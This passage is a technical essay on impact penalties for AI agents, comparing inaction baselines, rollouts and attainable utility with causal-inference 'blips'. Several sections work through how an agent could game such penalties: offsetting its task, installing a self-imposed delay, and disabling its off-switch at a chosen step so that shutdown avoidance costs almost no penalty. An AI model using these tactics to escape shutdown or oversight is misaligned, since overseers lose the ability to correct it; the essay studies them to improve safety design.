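and d₀ is zero because the two histories start in the same state. With the fixed inaction baseline, the agent that keeps the vase safe pays β and the agent that puts it back still pays nothing. A robot that blocks a fire exit all day and moves aside at the last moment also pays nothing. With discounting, what remains of the sum is γᵀ · d_T, which for a discount factor of 0.99 is less than 1% of the final deviation after 500 steps.

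Counting events instead of states gives the opposite result. Suppose the outcome is the number of vases that break during each time step. An agent that keeps the vase safe differs from the baseline once, at time 4, when the vase doesn't break. An agent that puts it back differs twice, at time 4 and again at time 6, so offsetting increases the penalty. The drawback is that counting events also penalizes the agent twice for merely delaying an event, and again for undoing a change that it should undo, such as by closing a door it has opened.

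Whether an offset succeeds depends on how coarsely the world is described. *low impact* describes an AI that cures cancer and then takes offsetting actions to keep annual death statistics constant. This leaves the total number of deaths unchanged but has an enormous effect on who dies. Naiff and Goel raise a related worry about offsetting old changes, since other people may have made decisions that depend on them. Suppose an agent builds a footbridge and the villagers sell their boats. Removing the bridge ten years later returns the number of bridges to its baseline value, but the villagers can no longer cross, as they could have done by boat if the bridge had never been built.

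### Never switched on, or always idle

"Had the agent done nothing" can mean that the AI never comes on, as in the proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein, or that it is present but always takes the no-op. Write Y(off) and Y(idle) for the outcomes in these two cases, and Y(active) for the outcome of what the agent actually did. Then

Y(active) − Y(off) = [Y(active) − Y(idle)] + [Y(idle) − Y(off)]

The always-idle baseline measures Y(active) − Y(idle), the effect of the agent's choices. Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison also includes Y(idle) − Y(off), the effect of the agent's presence, so the two baselines agree only if that effect is zero.

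An agent's presence can have a large effect when people rely on it. Suppose a hospital installs an agent to watch patients' alarms, and the nurses stop making their night rounds. If the agent ignores every alarm, its actions are the same as in the always-idle history, so its measured effect is zero. The harm shows up only in a comparison with the world where the hospital never switched the agent on, because there the nurses would have made their rounds. A chatbot raises a milder version of the problem. Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string as its no-op, but a user who gets an empty reply may waste time asking again, whereas a user with no chatbot would have looked elsewhere from the start.

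Armstrong and Levinstein try to keep the effect of the AI's presence small. They propose sealing the AI in a box so that people cannot see whether it is active, and any visible impact comes from its decisions. They also leave out variables tied directly to whether the AI is switched on, such as its electricity consumption. They concede that news that the AI had done anything at all might spread and influence economic policy or AI development, in which case even a harmless action would have a large measured impact.

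In Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, the signal that starts the AI fails to arrive. Its designers would then probably try again, so the AI would start a little later. An effect that would be huge compared with a world with no AI could look small compared with a world in which the AI starts later. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest preventing the AI from taking such later attempts into account.

A substitute can hide an agent's effect under either reading. *low impact* describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other does nothing. Each one's total effect is close to zero, because without it the other would have done almost the same thing. Their combined effect, compared with a world in which neither acts, may be very large. To measure it, a designer has to set both agents' actions to the no-op in the comparison.

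### Elapsed time and changes of plan

The fixed inaction baseline at time t depends on the starting state and on t. Lindner and colleagues show this in their notation, where a baseline is a function of either the initial state and the current time or the previous state. In the vase example, a rescued vase standing beside the belt incurs no penalty at time 3, because the vase in the no-action history is still whole. At time 5, the penalty for the same state is β. An agent can't compute its penalty from the current state alone, so the designer has to include a clock in the state.

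The starting time also affects what the penalty measures. If the designer restarts the comparison every morning, everything the agent did yesterday becomes part of the baseline. Naiff and Goel consider a limited window, in which the agent chooses a whole policy for the next τ steps and compares it with doing nothing for those steps. The agent may still offset within the window, and the penalty misses effects that appear after it. They still think it may be a reasonable compromise, because undoing a recent temporary change is often harmless or useful, while reversing an old one can do serious damage.

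A penalty that changes with time does not make an agent's plans inconsistent if the deviation measure depends only on facts such as whether the vase is whole. Plans are inconsistent over time, in the sense used here, if the agent would give up reward now to restrict what it can choose later. The agent cannot alter the no-action history, so once the state includes a clock, the penalty is an ordinary reward function, and having fewer choices can never help the agent. The robot that rescues a vase and puts it back is following the plan that was best from the start.

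The result is different if the measure depends on what the agent could do. Suppose attainable utility has one auxiliary goal, reaching a charging dock, which is worth 0.9ⁿ to a robot n steps away. The robot starts six steps away and stays there in the no-action history, so the baseline value is always 0.9⁶, or 0.531. Its task takes it to distances of 5, 4, 3, 4, 5 and then 6 steps from the dock. The deviations from the baseline are 0.059, 0.125, 0.198, 0.125, 0.059 and 0, which add up to about 0.565.

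Suppose the robot can install a delay in itself before it sets off, so that it can enter the dock no sooner than six steps after deciding to. The dock is then worth 0.9⁶ from every point on the path, and the penalty disappears. The robot would give up any amount of reward below 0.565β to install the delay, even though it never intended to visit the dock, because the penalty depends on whether that choice is available.

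A designer can make the robot's plans formally consistent by treating the delay as part of the state. The robot then prefers states in which the delay is installed, so it still installs it. The incentive comes from a deviation measure that counts the agent's own options. Using the starting state as the baseline would not change the incentive, because here the robot also starts six steps from the dock.

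## What does the stepwise inaction baseline measure?

The stepwise inaction baseline replaces only the agent's latest action with a no-op. For the action at step t, the penalty therefore depends on

Yₜ₊₁(a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, aₜ) − Yₜ₊₁(a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, 0)

Both sequences contain the same earlier actions, so the estimand is the immediate effect of one action, given the history. In the three-step example of the window, the box and the vase, the open window counts only at the first step, whereas under the fixed inaction baseline it still counts at the third.

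The stepwise penalty also depends only on the current state and action, so the designer doesn't have to add the time step to the state. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the agent has no incentive to offset, because it is penalized only once for each transition, at the same time as it is rewarded for that transition. Whether this is true depends on the deviation measure as well as the baseline.

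### Delayed harm

An immediate effect leaves out any harm that takes longer than one step to appear. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of putting a vase on a conveyor belt. Suppose a robot does this at step 0, and the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks at time 3. At time 1 the vase is whole, as it would have been after a no-op. At time 3 it is broken, but it would also have broken if the robot had done nothing at step 2, because it was already on the belt. The vase is in the same condition on both sides of every comparison, so the robot receives no penalty for breaking it.

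Inaction rollouts fix this by looking ahead. The designer takes the actual next state and the baseline state, simulates a run of no-ops from each, and compares the two simulated futures. Let I(s) be the state that follows s after a no-op, and let Vₓ(s) be, as before, how much of some source of value x the agent can get from state s. Krakovna and colleagues define the *rollout value* of s as

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · [Vₓ(s) + γ · Vₓ(I(s)) + γ² · Vₓ(I(I(s))) + …]

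The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so the rollout value is a weighted average of Vₓ along the simulated future. Separating the first term from the rest gives a recursion, which saves simulating each future from scratch:

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Vₓ(s) + γ · RVₓ(I(s))

(The recursion printed in their paper multiplies both terms by 1 − γ, which must be a mistake. If Vₓ is always 1, the average should be 1, but with γ = 0.99 the printed version gives about 0.01.) This form assumes a deterministic environment. In a stochastic environment, the last term becomes an average over the states that might follow the no-op.

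The penalty is then Σₓ wₓ · f(RVₓ(s′) − RVₓ(s)), the same value-difference measure with rollout values in place of values. In the vase example, V is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 afterwards. If the robot had left the vase alone, the rollout value would be 1. After the robot puts it on the belt, the vase is whole at times 1 and 2 only, so the rollout value is (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ². The difference is γ², or 0.98 when γ is 0.99. The robot now receives nearly the full penalty for breaking a vase at step 0, when it puts the vase on the belt.

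Adding rollouts changes the estimand. At any later time u, the two simulated futures differ by

Yᵤ(a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, aₜ, 0, …, 0) − Yᵤ(a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, 0, 0, …, 0)

This is the blip of aₜ, as Robins defined it for treatments. Vₓ may refer to things the agent could do, such as reaching a certain room, but this doesn't change the continuation policy, because only no-ops produce the states at which the designer evaluates Vₓ.

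### One future time or all of them

An action has a separate blip for each later measurement of the outcome. Vansteelandt and Joffe describe models that include all of these blips and simpler models that include only the effect on the outcome at the end of a study. With two treatments and an outcome measured after each, there are three blips: the early treatment's effect on the first outcome, its effect on the second outcome, and the later treatment's effect on the second outcome. The stepwise baseline without rollouts uses only each treatment's effect on the outcome measured right after it. It omits the early treatment's effect on the second outcome, so it misses delayed harm.

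A longer example shows how the penalties relate. A robot works for five steps in a room with two vases. At step 0 it puts vase A on the belt, where it will break at time 3. At step 1 it carries a box, and at step 2 it knocks over vase B, which breaks at once. It then does nothing for two steps. Each cell gives the number of vases lost at that time because of that action, assuming only no-ops after it. A dash marks times before the action could have had any effect.

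| Action | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Time 5 | Sum over times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0: put vase A on the belt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Step 1: carry the box | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2: knock over vase B | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Step 3: no-op | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 4: no-op | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Sum over actions | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Without rollouts, the stepwise penalty uses the first number in each row. These are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the robot receives a penalty for vase B but none for vase A.

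Krakovna and colleagues describe Turner and colleagues' method as comparing the two rollouts at a single future time. This is simple to compute, but the designer has to choose how far ahead to look. Reading each row at its second number still misses vase A, while reading it at the third catches both vases and counts each once. A single reading can also come too late, for example when a robot spills water that makes the floor slippery for one step and then dries.

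Krakovna and colleagues include every future time, as in the last column, but they discount later times. Economists use the same estimand. Battocchi, Dillon and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments*, consider a company that invests in its customers. They define the effect of one investment as the total change in revenue over all later periods, with later investments set to zero. In their two-period case, the effect is the extra revenue in the first period plus any part of the improvement that carries over into the second.

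Unlike a single reading, a sum over times makes the penalty depend on how long the harm lasts, as the fixed baseline's total does. In the table, each vase counts three times because it is broken for three time steps before the task ends.

### Why the blips add up to the total effect

The fixed inaction baseline measures the bottom row of the table, since by time 3 the owner has two fewer vases than if the robot had never acted. The two blips in the HIV data added up to the total effect in the same way, and effects add up like this for any number of actions.

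To prove it, fix one outcome Y that is measured after n actions. Let Wₜ be the value Y would take if the agent carried out its first t actions and then stopped:

Wₜ = Y(a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, 0, …, 0)

W₀ is then the outcome of never acting, and Wₙ is the outcome of the whole sequence. The blip of aₜ compares stopping just after that action with stopping just before it, so it equals Wₜ₊₁ − Wₜ. Adding up the blips gives

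(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + … + (Wₙ − Wₙ₋₁) = Wₙ − W₀

or, written out in full,

Σₜ [Y(a₀, …, aₜ, 0, …, 0) − Y(a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, 0, …, 0)] = Y(a₀, …, aₙ₋₁) − Y(0, …, 0)

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum is *telescoping*. The cancellation follows from algebra and needs no statistical assumptions.

Statisticians have long relied on this argument. In *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation*, Lewis and Syrgkanis (2020) trace it to a theorem that Robins published in 2004. In *DeepBlip*, Ma, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2025) trained a neural network to predict the blips of medical treatments from a patient's history. They chose a form of blip that lets doctors add up the predictions for any new sequence of treatments without retraining the network.

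The cancellation depends on the continuation policy. If the comparison at step t assumed that the agent kept acting, the blip of aₜ would include some of the effects of later actions, and those effects would be counted again when the later actions were evaluated. Battocchi and colleagues found this error in an existing method for forecasting revenue. A company that invests in a customer this month is more likely to invest again next month, so the method attributed part of the effect of next month's investment to this month's.

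It also matters which histories the blips come from, as with a drug whose effect depends on viral load. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that call software tools to do tasks such as handling customers' orders. Each time an agent proposed a call, the experimenters decided at random whether to have it reviewed before the agent went ahead. The effect of reviewing one call when no later call is reviewed is a blip. They distinguish this from the *policy gain*, which is the effect of reviewing every call of a given kind compared with reviewing none, and warn that adding up average blips doesn't generally give the policy gain.

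For example, suppose an agent makes two calls. It succeeds 50% of the time with no review and 70% of the time if a reviewer checks either call or both. Reviewing the first call has a blip of 20 percentage points. Reviewing the second has a blip of 20 points if the first wasn't reviewed and 0 if it was. If coin tosses decide which calls are reviewed, these two cases are equally common, so the second blip averages 10 points and the two averages add up to 30. But reviewing both calls raises the success rate by only 20 points. The telescoping sum gives the right answer, 20 + 0, because it uses the second blip after a first review, which is the history that reviewing everything produces.

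This difficulty disappears in the linear model that Lewis and Syrgkanis start with. Each unit of treatment at a given time has the same effect whatever came before, so it doesn't matter whose histories we average over. With vases and belts, though, an action's effect usually depends on earlier actions. A robot that has already broken a vase can't break it again, so the blip of a second blow is zero. A stepwise penalty handles this correctly while the agent is running, because it measures each action's effect from the state the agent has reached.

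### The advantage of acting over doing nothing

Reinforcement learning has a version of the identity that uses the *advantage* of an action. The advantage is how much better it is to take that action once and then follow a given policy than to follow the policy from the start. *Post Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Syrgkanis and Zhan, 2023) calls the blip analogous to the advantage.

In general, the blip and the advantage differ slightly. Syrgkanis and Zhan, like *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), define the blip for any continuation policy but always compare the action with a reference action, 0. The advantage compares it with the action the continuation policy would take. If the policy is to do nothing, that action is the no-op, and the two comparisons are the same.

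To see this in symbols, treat the outcome Y(s) as though it were a reward. Let V₀(s) be the discounted value of doing nothing from state s onward, scaled by 1 − γ like the rollout value, and let Q₀(s, a) be the value of taking action a once and then doing nothing. The advantage is

A₀(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) − V₀(s) = Q₀(s, a) − Q₀(s, ∅)

The right-hand side is a signed blip, summed over future times with discounting. It resembles the attainable utility penalty, except that after the action the agent does nothing instead of pursuing an auxiliary goal. The advantage equals γ times the expected difference in rollout value between the actual next state and the baseline state. The extra γ appears because V₀ starts at the present state and the rollouts start one step later.

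Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved what researchers now call the *performance difference lemma*. It holds for any two policies. When one of them is to do nothing and the other is the agent's policy π, it becomes

V_π(s₀) − V₀(s₀) = E_π[A₀(s₀, a₀) + γ · A₀(s₁, a₁) + γ² · A₀(s₂, a₂) + …]

The left-hand side is the agent's total effect on the discounted outcome. The right-hand side adds up the advantages of its actions over the states that it visits. The proof has four steps:

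1. Write V_π(s₀) as the expected sum of γᵗ · (1 − γ) · Y(sₜ) over all steps t.
2. Add V₀(sₜ) to the bracket at each step and subtract it again, which changes nothing.
3. Move each added V₀(sₜ) back one step, where it becomes γ · V₀(sₜ) because the earlier step has a smaller discount. The first one, V₀(s₀), has no earlier step to join and stays outside the sum.
4. The term at step t is now γᵗ times (1 − γ) · Y(sₜ) + γ · V₀(sₜ₊₁) − V₀(sₜ). Given the state and action at that step, its expected value is γᵗ · A₀(sₜ, aₜ).

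This is the telescoping sum again, with discounting and chance included. Kakade and Langford used the lemma to bound how far a learned policy falls short of the best one. They stressed that the average is over the states visited by the policy being judged, and that averaging over the other policy's states can mislead. Sawarni and colleagues' warning about adding up average blips comes from the same problem.

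### When the two baselines give the same total penalty

If a designer uses signed differences, so that gains reduce the penalty, the fixed inaction baseline and the stepwise baseline with rollouts can give the same expected total penalty.

The table of vases makes this easy to check. If the action at step t causes a loss at time u, the stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for it at step t, so the reward discount multiplies the penalty by γᵗ. The rollout extends u − t − 1 steps beyond the next state, which multiplies the penalty by a further γᵘ⁻ᵗ⁻¹, for a total weight of γᵘ⁻¹. The fixed baseline penalizes the same loss at step u − 1, when the state at time u appears, so the weight is again γᵘ⁻¹. Every cell therefore has the same weight under both baselines, although one sums the table by rows and the other by columns.

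With γ = 0.9, the weighted total is 4.39 under both penalties, and each vase accounts for half of it, but the timing differs. By the end of step 1, the stepwise penalty already totals 2.20 because the robot put vase A on the belt, while the fixed penalty is still zero.

The equality holds under these conditions:

- **Signed value differences.** The deviation measure must be a weighted sum of differences in value, with the same values and weights under both baselines and with f(z) = z. Unreachability doesn't qualify, because it is not a difference between two values.
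- **Matching discounts.** The rollouts must use the same discount factor as the reward. If the reward uses 0.9 and the rollouts use 0.5, the stepwise penalty for vase A falls to 0.44 and that for vase B to 1.42, although the fixed baseline still treats them equally.
- **Full-length rollouts.** The rollouts must cover exactly the time steps at which the fixed penalty applies. If that period has no end, γ must be below 1 and the values must be bounded.
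- **The same inaction.** Both comparisons must use the same no-op and the correct expected outcomes.
- **Matching weights.** Because the rollout value includes the factor 1 − γ, the stepwise weight β must be 1/(1 − γ) times the fixed one. With γ = 0.99 that means 100 times as large.

The condition on length fails easily in practice. Suppose a task ends as soon as the robot delivers its box, and the vase on the belt would break a minute later. The fixed penalty stops with the task, so the robot can avoid a penalty for the vase by finishing quickly. A stepwise penalty with long rollouts already penalizes the robot before the task ends. If the rollouts end before the vase breaks, the robot avoids the stepwise penalty too, whereas the fixed baseline would have penalized it if the task had gone on long enough.

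When all the conditions hold, every policy gets the same expected total under both baselines, so the agent has the same incentives, including the incentive to offset. In the earlier example, a robot earns a reward for locking a shed. Suppose the task lasts 20 time steps, with no discounting and no factor of 1 − γ, and a locked shed counts as a loss of 1 at each step. The robot locks the shed at step 0 and either leaves it locked or unlocks it at step 1.

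| Penalty (before multiplying by β) | Leaves it locked | Unlocks it at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, signed | 20 | 1 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, signed | 20 | 20 − 19 = 1 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, truncated | 20 | 20 + 0 = 20 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, absolute | 20 | 20 + 19 = 39 |

With signed differences, the stepwise penalty adds 20 when the robot locks the shed and subtracts 19 when it unlocks it, so the robot has as much incentive to undo the task as it does under the fixed baseline. A truncated difference subtracts nothing for unlocking, and an absolute difference adds 19 instead. Krakovna and colleagues' explanation, that the agent is penalized only once for each transition, is therefore incomplete, because this is also true of the signed version. The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting here only when combined with a measure that gives no credit for undoing a loss.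 Not letting gains cancel losses also affects how these penalties treat delayed harm.

Signed differences reward the agent for any gain over the baseline, whether or not anyone wants it, which is a good reason not to use them in an actual penalty. In the sushi restaurant, if an uneaten dish counts as valuable, an agent that takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it earns a bonus under both inaction baselines. The proof that these baselines create no incentive to interfere assumes that the deviation is never negative, but a signed difference can be negative.

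## What changes if the agent is assumed to keep acting afterwards?

A blip is the effect of one action when the agent does nothing afterwards. Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, instead assumes that the agent spends the rest of its time pursuing some goal as well as it can. In one of their examples, an agent that disables its off-switch gets a penalty of 1 under this assumption, but would get 250 if the comparison assumed no further action.

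### The attainable utility penalty

With its scaling term, the agent's reward is

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Each Qᵢ obeys the usual recursion for optimal behavior:

Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · E[maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

Taking the maximum makes an assumption about how the agent will act later. Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random for their experiments, so each penalty combined 30 hypothetical futures that the agent did not plan to carry out.

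Suppose one auxiliary goal is again to reach a charging dock, and the robot is six steps away from it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot can attain 0.9⁶, or 0.531, if it steps towards the dock now, and 0.9⁷, or 0.478, if it waits one step first. Before scaling, the step therefore adds 0.053 to the penalty, only because waiting would have delayed the robot's arrival. With a discount factor of 0.996, the same step adds only 0.004. Turner and colleagues likewise found that low discount factors penalize ordinary movement heavily.

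In Turner and colleagues' test environments, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can earn no auxiliary reward. The penalty before scaling then equals the scaling term, so the agent's reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ, whichever auxiliary goals the designer drew. This makes λ easier to choose, but the scaling still depends on the zero point of the auxiliary rewards. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every auxiliary reward leaves the best policy for each goal unchanged, but with a discount factor of 0.996 it adds 250 to every Q-value, which increases the scaling term and shrinks the scaled penalty. Turner and colleagues also suggest dividing by the penalty for some mild action, which avoids the problem because the added constant cancels when one Q-value is subtracted from another.

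*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses Q-values to compare actions with a no-op (the stepwise inaction baseline), but penalizes only negative effects.

### A blip followed by the best treatment

Biostatisticians arrived at the same difference while looking for the best way to treat patients over time. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues, 2014) defines a Q-function as the expected outcome of giving a treatment now and following the best rule from then on. The Q-value of treating minus the Q-value of not treating is the *optimal blip-to-zero*, a name the paper attributes to Robins (2004) and Moodie, Richardson and Stephens (2007). *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways* (Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser, 2018) defines the difference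 more generally as the effect of a treatment compared with a reference treatment, given the patient's history, when all later decisions are optimal.

To match this with the attainable utility penalty, let Yᵢ be the discounted total of auxiliary reward i from time t onward, and let dᵢ be the best rule for collecting it.

1. By definition, Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected value of Yᵢ(a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, a, dᵢ), given the history that led to s. The state must include everything in that history that affects later rewards.
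2. Likewise, Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the expected value of Yᵢ(a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, 0, dᵢ).
3. Their difference is the average of Yᵢ(a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, a, dᵢ) − Yᵢ(a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, 0, dᵢ), which is the optimal blip-to-zero of action a for goal i.

Each term of the penalty is the absolute value of this blip, so the penalty does not depend on its sign. A doctor, by contrast, uses the sign of an optimal blip to decide whether to treat.

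The agent follows the same rule in both futures, but its actions may differ. Wang and Tom (2025) point out in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* that patients who follow the same optimal rule may receive different treatments later, depending on what they received at first. If a patient misses a useful drug today, the optimal rule may prescribe it tomorrow, and the blip then measures only the effect of a day's delay.

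This assumption matters in the earlier example of an AI agent's two tool calls, where one review helps as much as two. If no review follows, reviewing the first call adds 20 percentage points to the success rate. If the best decision follows, reviewing the first call adds nothing, because a reviewer who skips it will check the second. Once the first call has been reviewed, reviewing the second also adds nothing. Both optimal blips are therefore 0, even though reviewing both calls raises the success rate by 20 points compared with reviewing neither.

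### The off-switch

In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch at one of the first two time steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step at which the agent is on. With a discount factor γ of 0.996, they calculate the two values at step 1 as follows:

- Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250.
- Waiting is worth γ/(1 − γ) = 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at step 2.

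The penalty before scaling is 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250. Scaling reduces the penalty to 1/249, so with the default λ of 0.67 the agent loses less than 0.003 of reward.

Their calculation leaves out the reward for the step spent waiting. The agent should earn 1 for that step under their definition of the auxiliary reward, because it is still on. Waiting would then also be worth 250, and the penalty would be 0. To match their figures, the calculations below also leave out this reward, and they omit the scaling term.

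| Plan | Total effect on time switched on | Sum of blips, no-ops afterwards | Sum of optimal blips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never disable the switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disable it at step 1 | 250 | 250 | 1 |
| Disable it at step 2 | 249 | 249 | 249 |

All figures are discounted back to step 1. The two plans that disable the switch have almost the same effect, but the optimal blips add up to 1 if the agent disables it at step 1 and 249 if it waits until step 2. A no-op at step 2 leads straight to shutdown, so the agent is penalized for everything it gains by staying on. After a no-op at step 1, the agent could still disable the switch at step 2, so disabling it at step 1 adds little penalty. An agent that wants to avoid both shutdown and the penalty should therefore disable the switch before its last chance to do so.

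### Why optimal blips do not add up to the total effect

Blips followed by no-ops add up to the total effect because each one starts where the one before it ended. To see what replaces this identity under another assumption, let μ be any continuation policy, V_μ(s) the value of following it from state s, and Q_μ(s, a) the value of taking action a once and then following it. Adding and subtracting V_μ(s) gives

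Q_μ(s, a) − Q_μ(s, ∅) = [Q_μ(s, a) − V_μ(s)] + [V_μ(s) − Q_μ(s, ∅)]

The first bracket is the advantage of action a over following μ. The second is the *cost of waiting*, meaning what an agent that follows μ would lose by pausing for one step. Write W_μ(s) for this cost. By the performance difference lemma, the discounted advantages along the path of the agent's actual policy π add up to V_π(s₀) − V_μ(s₀). The expected discounted sum of the blips is therefore

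V_π(s₀) − V_μ(s₀) + E_π[W_μ(s₀) + γ · W_μ(s₁) + γ² · W_μ(s₂) + …]

If μ is the policy of doing nothing, pausing loses no value and the sum is just the total effect. If μ is the best policy for an auxiliary goal, V_μ becomes the optimal value V*, and the sum is V_π − V* plus the value lost by waiting one step in each state the agent visits. V_π − V* can't be positive, since no policy does better than the best one, and the value lost by waiting can't be negative.

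For the agent that disables the switch at step 1, V_π and V* are both 250 and the only loss from waiting is 1, so the sum is 1. For the agent that disables it at step 2, V_π is 249, 1 less than V*. The loss from waiting is 1 at step 1 and 250 (249 after discounting) at step 2. The sum is −1 + 1 + 249 = 249, as in the table.

Wang and Tom give the medical version of the first step in this derivation. They define the *regret* of a treatment as what a patient is expected to lose by taking it now instead of the best treatment. They then show that an optimal blip equals the regret of no treatment minus the regret of the treatment given. What the agent loses by waiting is the regret of a no-op.

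These sums apply to signed differences for one auxiliary goal. The attainable utility penalty also takes absolute values and divides by a total that varies by state, so in general it won't equal either the total effect or the sum just derived.

### Doing nothing first, then measuring what is attainable

Turner and colleagues fix the off-switch case with a planning version of their agent, which has a perfect model of its environment. The agent simulates taking an action followed by no-ops until time step 9, then looks up how much of each auxiliary goal it could attain from there. For the baseline, it simulates no-ops throughout. If the agent disables the switch at step 1, it is still on at step 9 and can attain 250. In the baseline, it has been off since step 2 and can attain nothing, so the penalty before scaling is 250. They report that the length of the simulation made little difference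 as long as it covered the relevant events, which in this case means it has to extend past the shutdown.

The planning version assumes that the agent does nothing for several steps, then measures what the agent could achieve by acting from that point. As with rollout values, the no-ops determine how the world develops until the measurement. The outcome measured can be an ability or something like a temperature.

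Suppose a robot picks up the key to a chemical store and then does nothing. No chemicals spill, so a count of spills shows no effect, but a measure of what the robot could attain does, because the robot could now enter the store. Both measurements assume the same continuation policy, which is to do nothing.

For the one-step penalty, the distinction depends on how one describes the calculation. If the auxiliary reward depends only on the current state, as in Turner and colleagues' experiments, it cancels out of the difference, which leaves

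Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) = γ · (E[Vᵢ(next state after a)] − E[Vᵢ(next state after ∅)])

where Vᵢ is the most of goal i that the agent can attain from a state. The left-hand side is an optimal blip on the reward the agent would collect. The right-hand side is an immediate effect on the agent's abilities, with no continuation policy at all. The second description explains why the one-step version misses the off-switch: at step 2 the agent is still able to stay on whether or not it has disabled the switch, and the loss of that ability comes one step later. The planning version waits for the loss to appear. Its signed differences are ordinary blips on an ability, and if every simulation ends at the same time step, they add up to the agent's total effect on that ability at that time.

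### A jump without a landing

Lindner and colleagues object to simulating no-ops after an action. An agent may plan to jump and then land, but the simulation stops it from acting once it is in the air, so it is penalized for a crash it would have avoided. They propose that researchers develop other continuation policies, such as the agent's own current policy.

Suppose a robot jumps beside a glass cabinet at step 0 and steadies itself at step 1. If it didn't, it would fall and break the cabinet. A broken cabinet counts as a loss of 1, measured at the end of the task. Since the cabinet stays intact, the robot's real total effect is 0.

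| Assumed actions after the judged one | Jump | Landing | Signed total | Truncated total | Absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-ops | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The robot's own policy | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

With no-ops and signed differences, the credit for landing cancels the penalty for jumping. Truncated and absolute differences give no credit for preventing a loss, so the crash stays in the total. The objection therefore applies only when no-ops are combined with a deviation measure that gives no such credit. Continuing with the robot's own policy gives the right total when differences are truncated. With signed differences, however, the robot gets credit for each safe landing without a penalty for each jump, so it could improve its score by jumping repeatedly.

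The designer must also decide what the agent does in the comparison world, where Lindner and colleagues consider inaction the logical choice. If the agent follows its policy only in the actual branch, the penalty at each step compares the rest of its plan with never acting again. In the off-switch example, this gives the full 250 for disabling the switch at step 1. But a robot that plans to break a vase at its tenth step is penalized at all ten steps, even those where it does nothing. The result resembles the fixed inaction baseline, except that it repeatedly counts future harm instead of past harm.

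### Continuing with the agent's own policy in both worlds

The alternative is to assume that the agent keeps acting as usual in both worlds, which then differ only in one decision and its consequences. Statisticians use this comparison for *micro-randomized trials*, in which, for example, a phone app decides at random, hundreds of times per person, whether to send a prompt to exercise. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) defines the effect of one prompt on an outcome at the end of the study as the difference in that outcome between sending the prompt and withholding it, while the trial's policy governs every other decision. When this method was applied to the HeartSteps trial, earlier prompts appeared to do more for long-term habits than later ones.

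Qian contrasts this effect with the blip that removes all later treatments. With hundreds of decisions, models of such blips usually need more parameters than the data can support, and the two effects also mean different things. *Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) assumes no later treatment in its main analysis. It acknowledges that this choice depends on the scientific question, and extends its method to later policies between no treatment and the trial's own. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2024) also treats the later policy as a choice that affects how to interpret the result.

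One of Qian's examples shows how a prompt's effect depends on the policy. Suppose a prompt adds 1 to the outcome by itself, but two prompts in a row annoy the user and subtract 0.5. If the app sends each prompt with probability p, a prompt in the middle of the study has an average effect of 1 − p, because the possible prompts just before and just after it each lower the average by p/2. The same prompt therefore has an effect of 0.8 in a trial with p = 0.2 and 0.4 in a trial with p = 0.6.

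This dependence is a problem for an agent in training because the agent can change the policy that determines its penalty. Suppose two agents both disable the off-switch at step 1. If they had waited, one would have tried to disable it at step 2 and the other would not. Their behavior is identical, since neither ever reaches step 2 with the switch working. For the first agent, waiting has a value of 249 and the penalty is 1. For the second, waiting leads to shutdown and the penalty is 250. An agent can therefore avoid almost all of the penalty by adopting a policy of disabling the switch at step 2 if it still works. The same thing happened with the two AIs that each stood ready to do the other's task, except that here the substitute is the agent itself one step later.

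The own-policy comparison can also count harm twice. Suppose a robot picks up a hammer at step 0 and smashes a vase at step 1, and would make no other attempt if it missed either step. Without the hammer, it would not smash the vase, so picking up the hammer receives the full penalty for the vase, as does the blow. If the comparison assumes no-ops afterwards, only the blow is penalized. Penalizing preparation may be useful as an early warning, but the total penalty is 2 for one broken vase. Both errors follow from the general formula. When μ equals π, the term V_π − V_μ vanishes, and the sum contains only the cost of pausing in each state. That cost is small for an agent that would resume its plan, and large at every step of a plan that would fail if interrupted.

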